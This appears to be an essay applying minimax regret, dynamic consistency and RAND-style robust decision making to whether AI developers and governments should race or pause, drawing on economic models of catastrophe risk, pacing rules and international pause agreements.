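The author's other, stronger reply is that evidence gathered during a pause might fit both "this AI is safe" and "this AI is dangerous", so a pause might only give people more time to disagree. Pausing is worth 10 in the new state only if the pause lasts or helps researchers make AI safe. Otherwise the catastrophe arrives a few years later anyway, and the regret of cheating is only the loss of those years. The verdict depends on how much a year of delay improves safety, which some recent models are designed to estimate.

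### Rules for slowing down

Many people in the industry now want to slow development, which they call pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace.

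The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) lists four rules a government could impose:

- Companies stop improving their models for a time, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- Companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
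- Each company keeps its existential risk below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts versions of these rules into a model of one AI company. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts when coding is fully automated and ends when AI beats top experts at almost all mental work, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. It can come from operating a powerful model or from training a stronger one, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

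Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, which offered the figure "for the sake of example". In the same example, a good system of outside assessors would cut the risk to about 40 per cent, and Gan uses this to work out how productive safety research is. He calls the resulting numbers judgments, not estimates.

Under Gan's safety-first policy, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year and then follows the full-speed path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth for capability research and can use the rest for safety. Customers get no services for 30 months. They lose all of their services over the first two years and 13 per cent over five.

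Gan reports that this policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 8 per cent applies if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the main scenario, while the 75 per cent comes from the main scenario. If safety research were half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 93.5 per cent. In the main scenario, the safety-first policy leaves a 2 per cent risk. A version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research leaves 8 per cent but gives up less, at 4.1 per cent of five-year services.

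In that scenario, measured by catastrophe risk alone, the regret is 73 points for full speed, 6 for the cheaper version and 0 for the safety-first policy. To count lost services as well, suppose that losing 1 per cent of five-year services is as bad as adding *p* points to the risk of catastrophe. The safety-first policy is then best if *p* is below about 0.7, the cheaper version is best if *p* is between about 0.7 and 16, and full speed is best if *p* is above about 16.

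### Ten versions of safety research

Those comparisons assume that we know how productive safety research is. Gan also tests six rules under ten sets of assumptions, which we can treat as ten states. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed always has a 75 per cent risk, and sets each rule to delay progress by at most a year, except the safety floor, which moves computing power from customers to safety research and causes no delay.

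We can calculate regrets from Gan's results, first in points of catastrophe risk and then with a charge of 25 points for a year of delay:

| Option | Highest risk | Largest regret, risk alone | Largest regret, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 73.7 | 48.7 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59.7% | 5.5 | 17.1 |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 54.2% | 9.9 | 11.6 |
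| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 68.6% | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Risk ceiling | 99.5% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Older models for AI research | 87.1% | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Safety floor | 67.6% | 31.4 | 6.4 |

Minimax regret picks minimum shares if we count only risk. As the charge for a year of delay rises, the rule switches to the pause with safety research at about 18 points and to the safety floor at about 21. It never picks full speed, because the safety floor lowers the risk in all ten versions without causing any delay. The safety floor does deprive customers of some services, which the charge leaves out. If full speed and the pause with safety research were the only options, the rule would pick full speed when the charge exceeded about 44 points.

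Those are high penalties for delay. At Bostrom's rate of about one death per 40 people a year, the penalty would be about 2.5 points. A higher penalty could be justified because delay uses up the lead over a rival, which Gan's model represents only as a deadline.

The penalty for delay also depends on which delay we count. A 12-month pause at the start of the period delays its end by only about five months, because the company has more computing power when it resumes, while minimum shares delay the end by the full 12 months. Someone who cares mainly about late cures should therefore give the pause a smaller penalty, which would make it compare better with minimum shares.

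Every figure in the table contains a probability because even a fully specified version of safety research leaves the outcome to chance, whereas in the standard example a leader who races in H causes a catastrophe for certain. The rule therefore avoids probabilities over the ten versions but not inside each cell. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, a figure Gan cites from a group of forecasters, and all the hazards shrank in proportion, the safety floor would take over at a charge of about 6 points a year instead of 21.

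The result also depends on which versions are included. If we add one in which safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points in that version, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models, while an early pause lowers it by 4.7. The largest regret for minimum shares rises to about 10.1, just above the pause's 9.9, so the pause becomes the minimax regret choice even when delay carries no penalty.

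Gan also adjusts the rules separately for each version, which the government couldn't do without knowing which version was true. This matters little for minimum shares, whose effect on dates doesn't depend on how productive safety research is, but it matters a lot for the risk ceiling. A ceiling that causes a year of delay in the main scenario causes 52 months of delay if safety research is a quarter as productive.

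### When a middle option has a small regret

Middle options often have the lowest maximum regret because an extreme option is usually best in some states and very bad in others, while a compromise can be only slightly worse than the best option in every state. If a slower form of development had payoffs exactly halfway between those of racing and pausing in every state of the standard example, its maximum regret would be 35, compared with 60 for racing and 70 for pausing. Gan's minimum shares are this sort of option, since they come within 5.5 points of the best rule in all ten versions.

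But a leader who went at half speed might lose to the reckless rival in R and still cause a catastrophe in H. The largest regret for that option would then be 70, no better than for pausing.

The risk ceiling has a similar problem. In Gan's model, the company slows down only when the monthly risk reaches the ceiling, by which time its AI models are already powerful. If safety research is weak, the company then spends many months operating dangerous models without learning much. In one version, where safety research also advances capabilities, the ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 99 per cent.

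The AI Futures Project prefers risk ceilings because it thinks time is most valuable late, when smarter AIs can help with safety. Gan's results partly support this. The ceiling is the best of the six rules both when safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and when it scales with computing power. Gan's ceiling is also simpler than the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which assessors would reward companies for using safer designs and withdrawing models that misbehave, as well as for slowing down. The table is therefore evidence against relying on a ceiling alone, without early safety research, but it doesn't show that a well-run system of assessors would fail.

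### A rival that may or may not stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country, six months behind the leader. The follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it gets closer and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Either country's AI can cause the catastrophe. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

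If both countries race, the risk is 80 per cent. If both keep a 24-month pause, it is 6.7 per cent, and if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, it is 29 per cent. The leader's pause ends just as the follower draws level, so it assumes that the leader notices in time. All three figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both. If the follower's development simply continues, the risks are much higher:

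| State | Racing | Pausing, but restarting after 12 months if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps the pause; first to finish ends the danger | 80% | 7% |
| Rival races; first to finish ends the danger | 80% | 29% |
| Rival keeps the pause; both run to completion | 99% | 79% |
| Rival races; both run to completion | 99% | 94% |

Counting only catastrophe risk, pausing is better than racing in every state, so racing has a largest regret of 73 points and pausing has none. Two of the leader's other options are minimum shares, which uses 5 per cent of computing power for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, and the safety floor. If the rival races and the first to finish ends the danger, both do worse than pausing, with risks of 41 per cent for minimum shares and 57 per cent for the safety floor. If both countries run to completion, the risk is 86 per cent with minimum shares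 and 94 per cent with pausing alone. Across these states, the largest regret is 8 points for pausing, 34 for minimum shares and 50 for the safety floor. Pausing does well because it is a compromise, with a planned exit if the rival doesn't stop.

Suppose each year of pausing is as bad as *d* points of risk, so a kept pause adds 2*d* and a pause alone adds *d*. If racing and pausing are the only options, racing wins when *d* is above about 24. If we knew that the first country to finish would end the danger, racing would win only when *d* is above about 41. If we knew that both would run to completion, it would win above about 8. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes, which Gan assumes rather than derives.

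The risks also rise if development takes longer. If it takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk is 26 per cent if a 24-month pause is kept, 49 per cent if the leader pauses alone and 87 per cent for racing.

### Including the value of winning

These tables don't count losing to a rival as a loss in itself, although that is the main fear in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. Gan includes it in a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and meets no response gets 3.2, while the country still pausing gets 0.6. If each treats the other's action as fixed, racing is always better, so racing has a regret of 0.

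An agreement changes this by making cheating less attractive. Both countries pay for inspections, and a country that catches the other in time can restart, which gives both of them the racing payoff. At the start of a pause, the cheapest inspections that deter cheating cost each country 0.86 and catch a cheat in time about 32 per cent of the time. The leader's payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival cheats | Largest regret |
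|---|---|---|---|
| Race without an agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Sign and pause | 1.64 | −0.13 | 1.13 |

Minimax regret picks racing, but Gan finds that self-interested countries could keep this agreement. The results differ because the regret table includes a column for the rival cheating. In Gan's game, inspections make cheating no more profitable than complying, so the rival has no reason to cheat. A leader who trusts that reasoning can leave the column out and sign, while one who is unsure of the rival's payoffs will keep it and race. If inspections cost half as much, the largest regret is about 0.70 for signing and 1.07 for racing, so even a leader who keeps the column signs.

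Inspections become less effective over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need only 5.7 months after two years. Deterring it would then take more inspections, and in Gan's example the countries would no longer be willing to pay for them after 18.9 months. The 24-month pause behind the 6.7 per cent figure would outlast that agreement. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research would extend it to 25.5.

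The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. If Gan's game uses the main model's 80 per cent risk, a leader who catches the rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### When self-interest supports a joint pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler game that doesn't need inspections, in which two states each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and in a catastrophe each state loses *C*, which can be more than winning is worth. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that races against one that pauses is more likely to win.

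Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower one, their formulas give two thresholds for *C* in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) between two equally capable states. Whatever the other does, each state races if *C* is below about 1.6 and pauses if it is above about 8.9. In between, each wants to do what the other does, so the game has two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause.

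Minimax regret can choose between them. If *C* is 5, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.08 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pausing | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.11 |

Pausing is the better choice whenever *C* is above about 2.9. So a state that doesn't know what its rival will do should pause if a catastrophe would be at least about three times as bad as a safe win would be good.

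In this version, delay has no downside, which favors pausing. Two states that pause still get superintelligence eventually, with the same odds of winning as in a race. If pausing loses a tenth of the value of a safe win, the threshold rises from 2.9 to about 4.3, and each further tenth adds 1.3.

The thresholds also depend on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers that they acknowledge are uncertain. With a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for pausing would be about 3.8. This effect is small partly because the model ties speed to danger, so a state that takes less risk also gains less of an advantage by racing.

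A smaller prize for winning and more uncertainty about who would win both make a joint pause easier to support. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, pausing would be each state's best reply to a pausing rival once *C* passed 0.8 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and that a third option, developing AI while investing more in safety, would be rational in some narrow conditions.

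They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure *C*. A state could fear catastrophe more than before and still be well below the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for two competing companies that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities exceed what current safety knowledge can handle. Both companies race in equilibrium if the danger is low enough, and racing is not an equilibrium if the danger is high enough. In between, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

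## Regret when decisions come in stages

A leader who pauses this year can reconsider next year, when there may be different options or better information. In the tables so far, the leader mostly chooses only once. A rule is dynamically consistent if the plan it selects today is still the one it selects when the later steps arrive. Minimax regret is not dynamically consistent, even when nobody learns anything between steps.

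Suppose the crash safety programme is available, so that the largest regrets are 95 for racing, 70 for pausing and 80 for the programme. The leader pauses and intends to go on pausing. But the programme can only start this year, because the researchers it needs will take other jobs. Next year the leader still has enough of a lead to win in R, and the payoffs of racing and pausing are the same, but without the programme the best payoff in H falls from 95 to 60. Racing's largest regret is now 60 and pausing's is still 70, so the leader races.

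This is menu dependence spread over two years, and it can leave the leader worse off. If a year's delay reduces the payoff from racing by 2 points wherever racing succeeds, the leader ends up with payoffs of 98, 0 and 68. Racing at once would have given 100, 0 and 70, which is at least as good in every state.

### When news arrives

In *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011), Hayashi traces such reversals to two sources: the loss of options, as happened with the programme, and the arrival of new information.

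Changing course after news isn't inconsistent in itself. When racing and pausing are the only options, the rule's choice switches from racing to pausing if the leader learns that no rival is reckless, because that news removes R from the table. A leader who expected this news could have planned to race only if there is a reckless rival. Judged at the start, and ignoring the cost of waiting, that plan has a largest regret of 40.

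The inconsistency arises when a plan already specifies a response to some news and the rule rejects that response once the news comes. This can happen because a large regret in one state can keep smaller regrets in other states from affecting the choice. Suppose, for this example only, that a reckless rival would win during the first year, so any plan that begins with a pause has a regret of 70 in R. If no such rival appears, the leader can either keep a strict pause, with a payoff of 60 in both E and H, or loosen it, with a payoff of 80 in E and 50 in H. Measured against the three-option menu, the strict pause has regrets of 40 in E and 35 in H, and the loose one has 20 and 45. The largest regret of both plans is therefore the 70 in R, so they tie this year. Once news rules out R, the strict pause has the smaller maximum regret, 40 against 45, and a leader who had planned to loosen the pause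 keeps it strict instead.

If the leader has no probabilities and keeps measuring regret against the same options, news that rules out states can give the leader reason to change a plan only if that plan was tied for best. If another response has a smaller maximum regret after the news, then substituting it into the original plan would not have raised the plan's maximum regret at the outset.

When options also expire, new information can lead someone to abandon a plan that was clearly the best at the start. In Hayashi's example, an investor holds a stock that will first rise by 5 or fall by 7. After a rise it will go up another 14 or down 4, and after a fall it will go up 11 or down 9. The plan with the smallest maximum regret, 11, is to hold the stock at first and sell it only if it falls in the first stage. But once it has fallen, holding on has a maximum regret of 9 and selling has 11,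 so the investor holds on. If the investor still compared outcomes with selling at the start, which would have lost nothing, holding on would have a maximum regret of 16 and selling would still have 11, so the investor would sell.

### Counting options that have expired

Halpern and Leung therefore suggest continuing to measure regret against options that are no longer available. Next year the programme would still count 95 as the best payoff in H, so racing would have the same regret of 95 and the leader would keep pausing. Halpern and Leung prove that this prevents every reversal if the decision maker learns nothing new. Hayashi's model, by contrast, drops expired options from the comparison.

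Halpern and Leung's example is a student with an exam in two days. Suppose that playing today is worth 3 points to her and playing tomorrow is worth 2. If the exam is hard, she gains 6 points by studying on both days and loses 3 by never studying. Playing today and studying tomorrow has the smallest maximum regret, 3, so she plays today. The next day, if she compares only the two options left, the maximum regret is 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. If she also counts the lost option of studying on both days, the maximum regret is 3 for studying and 4 for playing, so she studies as planned.

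However, the method can lead two leaders with the same beliefs and the same remaining options to choose differently. Suppose both must choose between racing and pausing next year, but only one ever had the chance to start the programme. That leader pauses and the other races, because of an option that neither still has. Halpern and Leung use a similar pair of cases to show that this is unavoidable if choices must be consistent with the original plans. Those plans were different, so a rule based only on the remaining options would contradict one of them.

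It also matters how long an expired option should count. Halpern and Leung mention giving options different weights, and a leader could use a weight that shrinks over time. If regret measured against the programme is multiplied by this weight, minimax regret favours racing once the weight falls below about 0.74, so the shrinking weight only postpones the switch to racing. Counting expired options would also require a new government to count those its predecessor turned down. It is hard to see why it should, since pausing won't bring the programme back.

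### Binding oneself, or planning for the switch

The leader could instead commit itself this year, for instance with a law that fixes the pause for several years. It would then carry out the plan, whose largest regret is 70, unless next year's government repeals the law. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of a regulator that publishes an approval rule for new drugs and then rejects a drug that meets it.

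Sometimes it seems right to break the commitment. In an example that Lim and Park take from Stoye, 550 of the 1,000 people given one treatment do well, and 99 of the 100 people given another do well. The minimax regret plan chooses the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. This is the first treatment, with a surplus of 100 compared with 98 for the second, although nearly anyone who saw the results would choose the second.

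Lim and Park prove that carrying out a minimax regret plan amounts to acting on its least favourable prior, updated by the evidence. This prior is the probabilities over states that make the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. In the treatment example, carrying out the plan means acting as if the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, although the observed difference is 44 points.

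The example is extreme, because the plan assumes that a coin toss assigns each person to a treatment, which would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 people and found that the plan conflicts with a standard statistical test often enough to matter, especially when the success rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

A leader that can't bind next year's government can assume that it will switch and plan accordingly. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, calls this consistent planning and credits the idea to Strotz. The leader works backwards from the last decision and rules out every plan it knows it would abandon. In the example, this eliminates a lasting pause, because the leader would race next year. Racing now and racing a year late each have a largest regret of 95, while the crash programme has 80. The leader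 therefore runs the programme if there is no way to call it off once it has begun. Until now, the programme had affected the choice only by raising the other options' regret.

By the leader's own present standard, this is worse than a binding pause by 10 points of largest regret. It also leaves open whether plans the leader has ruled out should still count when it measures regret. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), an earlier paper by Halpern and Leung, finds reasons for either answer. The choice makes no difference here, because a lasting pause isn't the best option in any state when the programme is available.

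### What full consistency requires

Hayashi also finds that people who drop options once they expire can avoid reversals in every problem only if they maximise their expected payoff from the second stage onwards, using definite probabilities that they update as evidence arrives. The first choice can still involve a kind of regret, but only if some news arrives before the second stage.

If nobody ever departs from a plan, removing an unchosen option can never change a later choice. Hayashi shows that within a broad family of regret rules that includes minimax regret, only expected payoff has this property. So a leader who wants complete consistency has to either give up minimax regret or keep counting options that are no longer available.

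It is easier to stay consistent when only news arrives. A leader with a range of probabilities can minimise the largest expected regret across that range and still be consistent if the range is what economists call rectangular, meaning that any acceptable view of how likely each piece of news is can be combined with any acceptable view of what the news would imply. The condition is easy to violate. For example, a leader who says only that each state has at least a 25 per cent chance violates it, because E and H must be equally likely if R has a 50 per cent chance, but H can be twice as likely as E if R has a 25 per cent chance.

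Halpern and Leung combine the two requirements. They show that people must keep counting every option they had at the start, but that this isn't enough once they learn new information. In a second version of the exam example, the student learns overnight whether the exam is hard or easy. She has two sets of probabilities and trusts one less than the other. Her best plan is to play and then study, but whatever she learns, she then prefers to play again.

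Halpern and Leung prove that a version of the rectangular condition, adapted to sets of probabilities with different weights, rules out such reversals. They admit that conditions like this often fail in practice.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions how serious this conflict is, because consistency concerns contingent plans and so depends on which contingencies the decision maker has in mind. This objection is fair when nobody expected the news, but the leader in the standard example could easily foresee that the programme would expire.

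### A speed limit that needs no commitment

Another solution is to choose a policy that the government will never want to abandon. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that oversees a firm, such as an AI company, as it scales up a technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm can't undo its scaling. The regulator and the firm learn about the technology from the scaling and from waiting, and the firm may learn more. The firm gives the gains more weight relative to the harms than society does.

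Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of the many rules the regulator could use, including taxes and fixed caps, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how fast society would scale the technology with only the regulator's information, and forbids the firm to go faster. As evidence comes in, the regulator decides how far to raise the limit.

Suppose society gains 1 from each step if the technology is beneficial and loses 3 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 1 or loses 1. If there is nothing more to learn, society wants the step when the chance of benefit is above 75 per cent, and the firm wants it when the chance is above 50 per cent. So if the firm stops short of the limit, the evidence is bad enough that society would want to stop too. The full proof must also cover a firm that holds back because it expects to learn more later.

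The worst case is taken over everything the firm might privately learn and all preferences of this kind. It isn't taken over whether the technology is harmful, because the regulator starts with a definite probability of that. The limit maximizes society's lowest expected payoff across these possible firms. This guarantee concerns payoffs rather than regret, because the calculation doesn't include the best payoff society could have had in hindsight. Regret could still be large, for instance if the technology was beneficial all along and the limit held it back for years.

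Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Under the other policies, a firm might speed up or stop to influence later rules. The regulator might also learn enough to rule out the kind of firm that justified the policy, much as news about R removed the leader's reason for racing, or the technology might advance so far that the regulator no longer gains by following its plan.

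The limit has to be a hard one. In an earlier model, Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Robust Technology Regulation*, 2024) found that the worst case under a simple tax is a firm that sees no disaster and becomes just optimistic enough to continue. The resulting loss to society can be arbitrarily large.

None of this contradicts Hayashi's result, because the regulator has probabilities for the technology and the expected payoff of a policy doesn't depend on which other policies were available. But a leader who can't put a probability on H can't calculate the limit. The model also leaves out rival governments, so a government that used it to restrain its own companies could still lose to a reckless one abroad.

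### A pause with review dates

The two-option table leaves out one advantage of pausing, which is that the leader can resume development after a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise value restraint because it keeps open the option of stopping later. To include this in a regret table, we have to list "pause for a year, then decide" as an option of its own. With a cost of 2 points for the delay, and without the crash programme, the possibilities are:

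| Plan | E | H | R | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 100 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Pause throughout | 60 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Pause a year, learn the state, then choose | 98 | 60 | 68 | 2 |
| Pause a year, learn only whether R holds, then choose | 60 | 60 | 68 | 40 |
| Pause a year, learn nothing, then race | 98 | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| Pause a year and learn the state, but a reckless rival wins meanwhile | 98 | 60 | 0 | 70 |

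A year's pause is by far the best choice if the review is informative and the leader's lead lasts that long. If the lead is shorter than a year, racing now is the best choice. If the review finds nothing, the two options tie because only H affects the result, even though the pause is worse in E and R.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when firms should adopt AI, draws on earlier work that sets three conditions for waiting to count as a real option. There must be a credible right to act later, a limit on how much can be lost by waiting, and a later decision that matters. A pause that no government could lift would fail the first condition, a pause longer than the leader's lead would fail the second, at least in R, and a review that couldn't tell safe AI from dangerous AI would fail the third.

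Real evidence rarely rules a state out completely, which is a serious problem for minimax regret. Lim and Park point out that if the data are possible in every state, someone who starts with every possible set of probabilities still has all of them after seeing the data. A leader who refuses to judge likelihoods at all would therefore learn nothing from even a thousand reassuring safety tests.

Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give less weight to probabilities that predicted the evidence badly. Lim and Park instead weight each possible finding by its probability and minimise the average of the largest regret that would remain after it. In their setting, the leader never wants to drop a plan chosen this way, but has to estimate how likely each finding is before the review begins.

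A review might use Gan's model to judge whether safety research is moving fast enough. Without any safety research, the most powerful AI model Gan considers would be about 57 times as dangerous as a risk ceiling of roughly 1 per cent a month allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months in Gan's main scenario, so the whole task takes about 17 months. Six months of this research should therefore halve the danger about twice. Development can last at most 30 months if it is to finish no more than a year late. If a review after six months found fewer than about 1.2 halvings, and the pace didn't improve, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. However, nobody has yet measured safety research in halvings of danger.

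A leader who minimises regret might also never start looking. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, model a person who can pay to open boxes, any of which might hold a prize. When there are many boxes and they all cost nearly the same to open, the chance that a regret minimiser opens even one falls towards zero, for fear of searching in the wrong place. During a pause, a leader with dozens of equally promising lines of safety research to choose from might likewise start none of them. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations about where to begin would help.

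The government also has to decide what happens if a review is inconclusive. If the crash programme was available when the pause began but has since expired, the rule will favour resuming development, even though the original plan was to keep pausing. A leader who wants the pause to continue after an inconclusive review needs to make extension the default before the programme expires.

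## Robust decision making and the search for conditions under which a plan fails

A leader who plans to review a pause has to decide beforehand what to look for. RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 to answer such questions. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and search for the conditions under which it fails.

The more usual approach is to predict the future and then recommend whatever suits the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a RAND summary of the method, accept that this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, people argue about forecasts instead of plans, or they choose a plan that fails because the forecast was wrong. Robust decision making runs the analysis backward, starting from the plan:

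1. Decision makers and analysts agree on the goals, the options and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each option under many combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one future.
3. They score every run, usually by regret, and look for the conditions that separate the futures where a leading option does well from those where it does badly.
4. They compare the trade-offs between options, or go back to the first step with a revised option that deals with the weakness.

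They repeat this until the decision makers settle on a strategy.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. It hadn't considered climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency met its own targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. That happened in about 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures, and only in combination: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imports more than expected.

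RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose it with some extra recycling and storage, and the resulting plan failed in 25. Most of the improvement came from the reviews, which did not require a better climate forecast.

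### Small regret in many futures

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote RAND's 2003 book on robust decision making, which defines a robust strategy as "one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". They find no guidance on how small the regret has to be, and presume that decision makers set their own threshold. The regret can be absolute or relative.

This standard can favor a different option than Savage's. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 futures. Option A has a regret of 5 in 990 of them and 80 in the other ten, while option B has a regret of 40 in all of them. Minimax regret picks B, because its largest regret is 40 and A's is 80. If a regret of up to 10 counts as small, A does well in 990 futures and B in none, so A is the robust choice. RAND's definition gives little weight to the ten futures that decide the choice under Savage's rule. That seems reasonable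 if a regret of 80 represents a budget overrun, but much less so if it represents everyone's death.

In the standard example, the answer depends on the threshold:

| Largest regret that counts as small | Racing does well in | Pausing does well in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | E and R | H |
| 40 | E and R | E and H |
| 60 | all three states | E and H |
| 70 | all three states | all three states |

Counting futures also makes the result depend on how many futures analysts list. If they replace H with ten futures that have the same payoffs, then at a threshold of 30 pausing does well in ten of the twelve futures and racing does well in two. Minimax regret wouldn't change. This is one reason philosophers ask whether robust decision making relies on probabilities after all.

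Scoring by regret also brings back menu dependence, which the water agency avoided by judging each plan against a fixed cost target. But in a bad enough future, every plan misses a fixed target, and the analysts can no longer tell which plan did least badly.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) is an early study that shows the whole procedure, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) uses the same policy question to demonstrate the method. Governments can cut carbon emissions by taxing them or by subsidising cleaner technology. Economists usually prefer the tax because it makes everyone pay for the harm they do, while a subsidy distorts the market. But a subsidy may be worth its cost if early buyers help later ones by bringing prices down or showing how well the technology works.

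The model simulates many producers that choose among energy sources with high, medium and low emissions. They differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it, and its price may fall as more of them buy it.

Robalino and Lempert compared three options. The first was a tax that started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year, but returned to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The second was a subsidy of 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology, which would end permanently once the technology had half the market, or if it still had less than a fifth after 15 years. The third combined the two. All three could respond to events, but only by rules fixed in advance.

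The model has more than 40 parameters, and there was no good evidence for how probable the values of many of them were. Robalino and Lempert instead searched for combinations of values that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also required any new technology to take at least 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market. This limit still allowed faster growth than energy technologies have had in the past. The search produced 1,611 plausible futures. Across them, emissions over the coming century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons of carbon a year.

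The two researchers then looked for the parameters that most affected whether low-emission technology would have more than a fifth of the market in 2045. They kept four: how far prices fall with use, how much producers differ, how many others each producer consults, and how strongly producers dislike risk. They added the severity of climate damage, varied these five and held the rest at their averages. An option's regret in each future was how far the present value of world output between 1995 and 2045 fell short of its value under the best option for that future.

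The tax alone was best when producers were alike, learned little from one another and faced prices that barely fell with use, as the standard economic argument assumes. Once differences among producers, learning and falling prices became significant, combining the tax with a subsidy was generally better. Robalino and Lempert found no case where subsidies alone were a viable response. The combination also did better when producers hardly minded risk, because the subsidy then sped up the technology's spread very cheaply. It did better again when they were very averse to risk, because a few bad early experiences could otherwise deter everyone from adopting the technology. When their aversion to risk was moderate, the tax alone did better.

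Holding most parameters at their averages could have hidden exceptions, so they searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameter values for futures where the tax alone did better. Besides the cases they already knew about, they found such futures only where producers learned nothing, where producers learned little and were all alike, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other futures, chance made the results vary too much to tell which option was better.

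This search is a strength of the method because analysts use it to try to prove their own conclusion wrong. But it can only find exceptions that the model allows. In an earlier version of the model, climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of on the carbon dioxide that had built up in the air, and the results were less favourable to the combination. Running more futures wouldn't have revealed this, because every future in the study uses the same kind of damage formula. Robalino and Lempert also concede that their assumption that producers question one another at random is almost certainly a poor description of real networks.

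### Trimming a box around the failures

In the carbon study, the researchers chose which conditions to examine partly by judgment and merged four of them into a single index. RAND researchers later developed scenario discovery, which uses an algorithm to search for the conditions. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the aim as finding the sets of future conditions that could lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

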